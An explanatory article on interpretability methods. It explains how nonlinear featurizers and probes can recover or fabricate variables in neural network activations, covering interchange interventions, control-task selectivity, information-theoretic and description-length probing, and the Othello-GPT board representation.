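# When Nonlinear Featurizations of Activations Recover a Model's Real Variables

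## Activations, featurizers and causal variables

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes in. The list at one layer and one position (in a language model, one word or word fragment of the text) is called an activation. Researchers can record every activation exactly and overwrite any of them during a run. But activations are hard to interpret because a typical one has hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which individually correspond to anything with a name.

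To interpret a network's activations, researchers propose a variable that the network might compute with, such as the carry digit when it adds 17 and 25, and look for a map from activations to that variable. Most such maps have been linear, meaning they compute weighted sums of an activation's entries. Linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores in a curved or entangled form. Flexible nonlinear maps, often small neural networks themselves, can recover such a variable, but they can also do arithmetic. If a flexible map outputs the correct carry digit, the digit may already have been in the activations, or the map may have computed it from the two numbers in the sum.

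### Swapping one variable between two runs

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a probe that predicts parts of speech from the intermediate layers of a network that rates the sentiment of a text. A featurizer (some papers call it an alignment map) re-expresses the whole activation in new coordinates, in the hope that one coordinate, or a small group of them, matches a meaningful variable. It is usually invertible, so that researchers can convert the new coordinates back into an activation that the network can process.

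Researchers hypothesize a simple algorithm for the task, and its intermediate quantities are the causal variables. For example, the carry digit is a causal variable in the schoolbook method for addition.

The basic test of a featurizer is the interchange intervention, which *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates with the sums 17+25 and 30+47. The first sum has a carry of 1 and the second a carry of 0. Someone who works out 17+25 but uses the carry from 30+47 will get 32 instead of 42. The intervention tests whether the network also outputs 32 when researchers replace the carry feature in its activations for 17+25 with the one from 30+47.

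1. Run the network on the base input, 17+25, and on the source input, 30+47, and record the activation at the chosen layer in each run.
2. Encode both activations with the featurizer.
3. In the base's coordinates, overwrite the ones that supposedly hold the carry with the source's values. Leave the rest alone.
4. Decode the result with the inverse map, put it back into the base run, and let the remaining layers finish.

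The intervention takes the carry coordinates *C* from *φ*(*h*ₛ) and the rest from *φ*(*h*ᵦ), where *φ* is the featurizer and *h*ₛ and *h*ᵦ are the source and base activations. It then applies *φ*⁻¹ to the combined vector, and the network continues from the result. An output of 32 counts as a success. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs that succeed. The choice of pairs matters a lot because a pair whose base and source have the same carry succeeds even if the swap does nothing.

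An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm always have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the network. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely the two match.

Researchers usually find the featurizer by optimization. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random rotation of the activation space, runs many interchange interventions, measures how far the outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. The training objective is therefore close to IIA, which is also the score. A high IIA on fresh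 pairs shows only that the family of maps searched contains one that passes this test.

### A variable that no linear classifier can read

An example with two neurons shows why a nonlinear featurizer can be useful. Suppose the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each always +1 or −1, and let the variable *v* be their product.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *v* = *h*₁*h*₂ | New coordinates (*v*, *h*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
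| +1 | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | (+1, −1) |

A linear classifier computes a score *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *b* and predicts *v* = +1 when the score is positive. The scores of (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) must both be positive, and they add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The scores of (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) must both be negative, but they also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. Because *b* can't be both, no linear classifier gets all four cases right, and the best one gets three.

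The map *φ*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*h*₁*h*₂, *h*₁) gives *v* = *h*₁*h*₂ its own coordinate. It is invertible on these four activations because *h*₁² = 1, so multiplying *v* by *h*₁ recovers *h*₂.

Suppose the rest of the network multiplies the two neurons and answers "yes" when the product is positive. With (+1, +1) as the base and (−1, +1) as the source, the new coordinates are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Swapping in the source's *v* gives (−1, +1), which decodes to the activation (+1, −1). The network multiplies these values, gets −1 and answers "no", as the algorithm "answer yes if *v* is +1" predicts. The swap also matches the algorithm for every other pair of base and source, sixteen in all, so IIA is 100%. Copying only neuron *h*₁ succeeds on eight of the sixteen pairs, and swapping one coordinate after a rotation succeeds on at most twelve.

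Copying both neurons also succeeds in all sixteen cases, but only because it replaces the entire base activation. An interchange intervention is informative only if there is something it should leave unchanged. In *MIB*'s multiple-choice task, the hypothesized algorithm has two variables, the position of the right answer and the answer itself. Copying the full activation located a variable in some layers but did badly on average, because it cannot change one variable without the other.

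If the later layers computed |*h*₁ + *h*₂| − 1 instead of the product, the result would be the same on all four activations, but swapping the single direction *h*₁ + *h*₂, a linear operation, would now succeed on all sixteen pairs. Some of these swaps create activations, such as (0, 0), that the network never produces on its own. A linear swap can therefore work for a variable that a linear classifier cannot read, and whether it works depends partly on how the network treats such activations.

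In the multiplying network, the layer does not yet contain *v*. It holds the two factors, and the featurizer multiplies them before the network does, yet IIA is perfect. Geiger and colleagues found the same problem in BERT, an early language model, using only a rotation as the featurizer. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that matched the variable "this word entails that word" (*dog* entails *animal*) with 100% IIA. A second rotation inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the subspace stored the words rather than the relation between them. They also tried to extract an object's identity from the subspace for "these two are equal" in a small network that compares pairs of objects. IIA stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so that network does seem to have computed the relation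 by that layer.

### Three hypotheses about encoding

Whether to allow a map like (*v*, *h*₁) depends on how one believes networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about this and pairs each with a kind of featurizer.

Under the privileged bases hypothesis, individual neurons carry the variables. The featurizer is then the identity map, and the search is only over which neurons to swap. Some evidence supports the hypothesis, including single neurons in language models with a recognizable meaning, but many neurons take part in several unrelated variables at once.

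Under the linear representation hypothesis, variables lie in directions or flat subspaces that may span several neurons, which justifies using rotations as featurizers (or, slightly more generally, orthogonal matrices, which also allow reflections). Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "*p* and *q*". Its weights rotate the inputs, coded as 0 and 1, by 20 degrees, so neither variable matches a single neuron. The network answers "true" when the sum of its neurons exceeds 1.8. If *p* is false and *q* is true in the base input, and both are true in the source, copying *p* from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron gives a sum of about 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Rotating both activations back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate from source to base, and rotating the result forward again gives a sum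 of 1.88, so the network answers "true".

Under the nonlinear representation hypothesis, variables may have curved or entangled codes of any shape, as *v* does, so the featurizer has to be a flexible invertible function. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, a neural network whose structure guarantees an exact inverse, and make it more powerful by adding layers or width. An invertible map loses no information, but it can still perform computation.

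Each family of maps contains the one before it, so the best map in a larger family scores at least as high on the same pairs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Causal Abstraction* against building linearity into the theory. They reason that rotations will suffice if the linear hypothesis is right, but that a theory restricted to rotations would rule out structure that exists if it is wrong. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it sets no limit on how flexible the maps can be. That is a problem because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. IIA alone therefore cannot show which hypothesis is right, and researchers need some assumption about encoding from another source.

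### Three meanings of "recover"

Much disagreement about nonlinear featurizers comes from the word "recover", which can mean that the activation contains the information, that the network uses it, or that the featurizer's coordinates are the only ones that fit.

Presence is the weakest claim. The evidence for it is a probe's accuracy on held-out examples, compared with a suitable baseline. Presence is also easy to achieve, because if a layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, every function of the input is present in it, and a strong enough probe could in principle extract any of them. If the two neurons from the example stay the same but the rest of the network outputs *h*₁ and ignores *h*₂, the activations don't change, so every probe scores the same as before, even though *v* now has no effect on the output.

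Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information that is useless for a network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one such network still told past from present 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data (guessing gives 50%). Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a simple bag-of-words model, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from about 84% to 60%. A model can also fail to use information that would help. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's last layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model got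 wrong.

To show that a network uses a variable, researchers have to intervene. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Across five resamples of the data, the gap shrank to roughly 10% against 6%, but the ranking stayed the same in every resample.

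Interventions are necessary but not sufficient to prove this claim. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a thought experiment that needs only linear maps. A language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and an added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The featurizer uses a coordinate at 45 degrees between that neuron and the direction that sets the verb's number. Swapping this coordinate's value between inputs turns part of any gender difference into a change along the number direction, which can change the verb from *is* to *are*. Gender then appears to control the verb's number. They explain that a causal variable has an input side (what determines its value) and an output side (what it does), and that a featurizer can join the input side of one thing to the output side of another. Evidence that a model uses a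 variable should therefore include some reason to think that the two sides are connected without intervention.

The strongest claim is that only one map fits, and it fails for the two-neuron network because (*v*, *h*₂) passes all sixteen trials, just as (*v*, *h*₁) does. Both maps include *v*, but they differ in the other variable and so change *v* in different ways. Changing *v* with *h*₁ held fixed flips the second neuron, while holding *h*₂ fixed flips the first. More trials of the same kind cannot distinguish the maps. A network that also output *h*₁ would distinguish them, because only (*v*, *h*₁) leaves that output intact when *v* changes. The algorithm can be ambiguous too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network.

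Some ambiguity in a representation is harmless, such as whether a coordinate holds *v* or −*v*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows which changes of representation are guaranteed to leave a given causal abstraction intact. Variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to such harmless changes. A high score cannot establish identifiability, which requires a proof that every alternative that fits the data and assumptions differs only by harmless changes. The proof must use something beyond the activations, such as an observed label that shifts the distribution of the hidden variables.

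## Probes that learn random labels

A probe's accuracy is evidence that an activation contains a property, but some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself. With enough weights and training examples, a probe can memorize each word's label, which only requires that the activations distinguish one word from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorize by training them on random labels.

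### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. ELMo starts with word vectors that ignore context (layer 0) and passes them through two more layers. Most of the experiments used layer 1. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated with its grammar, with about 40,000 sentences for training.

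One real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the matching control task, Hewitt and Liang ignored grammar and drew one of these tags at random for each distinct word, with common tags more likely. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If *dog* is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it has that tag in both the training and test sentences. To predict the tag correctly, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and output the tag it learned for that word. Apart from lucky guesses, it can succeed only on words that occurred in training.

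The other real task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the head of *dog* is *barked*. The control task gave each word one of three rules at random: its "head" is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. It used these rules instead of a fixed random position for each word because sentences differ in length.

The simplest probe for tagging is linear. It computes 45 weighted sums of the activation's entries and turns them into probabilities for the 45 tags. The alternatives were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Finding heads involves pairs of words, so the simplest probe for that task is bilinear, meaning that its score for a pair is linear in each of the two activations. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the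 control task. These are the results on layer 1 with default settings, in percent (small mismatches are due to rounding):

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
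| Heads | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear tagging probe scores 97.2 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 26.0. The MLP with one hidden layer scores 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity is 4.5. Moving from the linear probe to the MLP added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones.

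### Why equal accuracies hide different selectivities

The two probes tie on the real task because a probe can do well at it in two ways. It can pick up a regularity in the activations, such as a direction that separates nouns from verbs, or it can memorize each word's usual tag. Memorizing works well because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that a lookup table built from the training data correctly tags 86% of the words in an English test set. Random tags can only be memorized, which is why the two probes score differently on them.

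The probes' sizes fit this explanation. An ELMo activation has 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has 45 × 1,024, or about 46,000, weights. The MLP with one hidden layer has about 1.07 million. The extra million weights barely help with the real tags, but they can store many arbitrary word-tag pairs.

A smaller MLP is much less able to learn random labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, real accuracy barely changed (97.2%) but control accuracy fell to 80.6%, so selectivity rose to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also helped at some settings. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some entries during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it mostly didn't help. It lowered the selectivity of the two-layer tagging MLP from 4.2 to 3.4.

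Selectivities from different tasks are hard to compare. Learning one of three rules per word is easier than learning one of 45 tags, which probably explains some of the low selectivities for predicting syntactic heads.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations. The linear tagging probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, which would suggest that layer 1 represents parts of speech slightly better. But the probe's selectivity was 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, so the probe gets more of its accuracy there from lookup. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other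 tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper then questions whether control accuracy can be credited to the probe alone.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole idea of holding probes back. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an activation *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *T*:

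*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once the activation is known. We can't compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because the probe's average loss in bits equals *H*(*T* | *R*) plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's own errors. Subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a deliberately weak probe just gives a worse estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy.

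They then use the same argument to criticize probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about anything else. A network computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They contain no less if different sentences give different activations, which is almost certain with real-valued vectors. We therefore know before training any probe that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text, so even a perfect probe would teach us about English but nothing about BERT.

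Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks themselves. Real words are ambiguous (*love* can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives every word a single tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, since learning a language involves memorizing many words. The first point is correct but does little to undermine control tasks, because they are supposed to reward only lookup. The second matters more for building a good tagger than for finding out what ELMo contributes.

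They accepted that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, which is what many users of simple probes have in mind. But "ease of extraction" needs its own definition, which they left to others. Counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations always contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But the measured information was higher for BERT in only five languages (by 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English), and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data.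 So even their powerful probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that Hewitt and Liang's method of controlling the labels is equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' method of controlling the representations, as long as the control is randomized.

### Information that a limited reader can use

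One definition of ease was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest it can reach without seeing *X*. The usable information, which they call *V*-information, is the difference:

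*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every function. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text.

The two-neuron example, in which *v* is the product of two neurons that are each +1 or −1, works the same way. If all four cases are equally likely, the neurons carry one bit of mutual information about *v*, but none of it is usable by linear classifiers that output probabilities. If you multiply each case's score by the correct answer, +1 or −1, the four results add up to zero whatever the weights, so confidence gained on some cases is lost on others. Because the loss grows faster for wrong answers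 than it shrinks for right ones, the average can't fall below one bit, the loss from guessing at random. A linear classifier can still get three cases right, but its loss on the fourth cancels the gain. After the featurizer gives *v* its own coordinate, linear classifiers can get arbitrarily close to using the full bit, even though the mutual information hasn't changed.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the data-processing argument but conclude instead that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They treat the family of predictors, which researchers should choose for reasons outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. This makes the assumption explicit but does not determine whether a linear or a nonlinear family is right.

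They also found a more direct way to deal with word identity. They train one probe on a word's context-free vector together with its activation and another on the context-free vector alone, then subtract the second score from the first to measure only what the activation adds. When separate probes were trained on the activations and the word vectors, ELMo's layer 1 scored 0.20 bits above the word vectors for coarse parts of speech, and layer 2 scored 0.16 bits above them. Their conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between the layers therefore came from information already in the word vectors, which supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation.

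### Charging the probe for its complexity

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the large probe but also measures the effort it takes to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits to send. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total number of bits has to account for the probe too.

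Their online code charges for the probe indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to compress the next block.
4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until Bob has every label.

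With *K* possible labels and *S* blocks, where *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on those labels, the total length in bits is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over *i* = 1 to *S* − 1.

Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. For the Penn Treebank's 950,000 training tags, the first block is about 950 tags and takes about 5,200 bits to send. If a probe finds a regularity early, the remaining tags take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorize word by word needs extra bits whenever a new word appears.

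They tested this on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and the MLP with two hidden layers, which was one of the least selective probes in the original study.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

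On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On layer 1, they took more than five times as many. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

They also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes neurons that save fewer bits than they add. It gave similar code lengths. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training determined these sizes, whereas Hewitt and Liang had picked their smaller probes by hand.

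A probe's measured complexity still depends on choices researchers make. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that any explicit penalty on weights assumes a prior, a judgment about which weights should be penalized least, and that one can always pick a prior that favors a particular probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure.

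They instead report the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep only the probes that no other probe beats on both. The curve through these probes is the Pareto frontier, and the area under it gives a summary score. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the size of the weight matrix. For MLPs, they measure it by how well the probe fits shuffled labels on its own training data.

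Scoring probes by simplicity alone can favor a representation that contains no grammar. The simplest accurate taggers use a one-hot code, a vector with a separate entry for each word in the vocabulary. Even the full frontier of accuracy and complexity did not favor BERT on part-of-speech tagging. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText were more accurate than BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, which can nearly be solved from word identity alone, so a better way of scoring probes does not fix the problem. When they switched to full dependency parsing, which requires the structure of the whole sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes, although in Marathi it was still slightly behind fastText.

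### Control tasks on large language models

Researchers still use control tasks on much larger models, sometimes in a form close to the original. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for twelve properties, including part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 points during the training of the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured how well a probe can decode a property by its selectivity rather than its raw accuracy. They also measured how strongly the model's training loss depends on the directions each probe uses, and subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. This difference first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for eleven of the twelve properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

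Probes can also use shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so that only a probe that detects position can learn it. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes had positive selectivity against this second control, meaning they scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gap was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

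Some recent control tasks cannot detect memorization. Hewitt and Liang's control can, because the same words, with the same random tags, appear in both training and test sentences. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), on models that process images and text, gives each question in a benchmark a random answer from A to D. It scores probes by cross-validation, so the test questions are new to the probe. Even a probe that had memorized every training question would score about 25% on them, whatever its size. Selectivity then amounts to accuracy above chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control probes on a parity task also stay near chance, between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reach almost 100%. That is a useful check that the answers have not leaked into the test, but it is little evidence of how much a probe could memorize. *Learning to Look at the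 Other Side* (2025) uses randomly sampled labels and reports high selectivity for MLP probes on BERT and a small Llama model. That result can rule out memorized words only if each word kept the same label throughout.

### What high selectivity leaves open

With Hewitt and Liang's control, high selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorizing an answer for each word. The probe may still have computed the property from other information in the activation, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, goes too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

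In the carry-digit example, suppose a layer stores only the last digits of the two numbers, *a* and *b*. The carry is 1 exactly when *a* + *b* is at least 10, so a linear probe that adds the two and compares the result with 9.5 is always right. If each of the 100 possible digit pairs is instead given a random label, two weights and a threshold cannot fit them all. The probe therefore does badly on this control task and its selectivity is high, even though the probe did the addition itself. Description length has the same weakness, because a short rule gives a short description length whether the network or the probe applies it.

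Hewitt and Liang saw a possible case of this in their own probes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them into a category that the activation did not contain. Pimentel and colleagues took the same errors as a reason to use a better probe.

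Selectivity also cannot show that the network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes that succeed on networks with random weights.

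Low selectivity does not show that a property is absent. The MLP with two hidden layers was the most accurate probe at finding heads. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned it and the bilinear probe for selectivity, the MLP found 92.8% of heads and the bilinear probe 91.0%, although the MLP's selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe. They took this as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and concluded that a nonlinear probe is sometimes the better choice.

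## Othello boards and stored sequences: two nonlinear codes

When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, the network may store the variable nonlinearly, or the probe may have done the last step of the computation itself. Researchers have worked out much of what happens in two small networks. One predicts moves in the board game Othello, and a linear probe was enough once researchers chose a better variable. The other memorizes sequences, and there linear maps failed but a short nonlinear formula worked.

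### A board that the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can flip discs far away, so a list of moves does not directly show what is on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square where a player can place a disc, and the network learned only to predict a legal next move. It has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, and they trained a second version on championship games. After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of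 the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

They then trained linear probes and nonlinear ones (MLPs with one hidden layer) to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

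| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control, much like the random labels Hewitt and Liang used to measure selectivity. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, so a probe powerful enough to replay the game from that information would do well on them. The nonlinear probe did not do well, so it must have relied on something the trained network had learned. But this control cannot rule out that the probe takes intermediate results from the trained network and does one more step of computation itself.

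Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board. They chose a square with, say, a white disc and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the network uses a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

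### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Experts disagreed about the conclusion. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted the probe was computing colors from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's coauthors, expected a truly nonlinear one. Nanda's own clue was a single neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colors on even-numbered moves.

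Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. The rules are the same for both, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of by color. The best linear probe scored 75.0% on the color labels and 99.6% on the new ones. The nonlinear probe had reached 98.7% on the color labels.

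To see why the first coding looked nonlinear, let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let *m* be +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc's color is then the product of the two:

| Player to move | *t* | Disc's owner | *m* | Color = *tm* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | +1 | Yours | −1 | −1 (white) |
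| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | Yours | −1 | +1 (black) |

As in the two-neuron example, a linear classifier can read *t* or *m* but not their product, which a small MLP can compute. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing this product. If so, a linear probe should be able to read colors when *t* is fixed. Nanda trained one only on positions with the same player to move, and it was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once Nanda flipped its predictions.

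The old linear probe's score fits this explanation too. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so slightly under half of the squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colors to the rest at random would score about 73%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

The successful interventions did not reveal the mistake, because each edit changed a disc without changing whose turn it was. If black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning "yours" into "mine", so both codings predict the same legal moves. To distinguish them, one could copy the code for a square from a run with white to move into a run with black to move, and check whether the disc keeps its color or its owner. The activations did determine the color of every disc, but the variable the network stored was ownership, and Li's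 nonlinear probe computed the color from the activations.

The new variable made the interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

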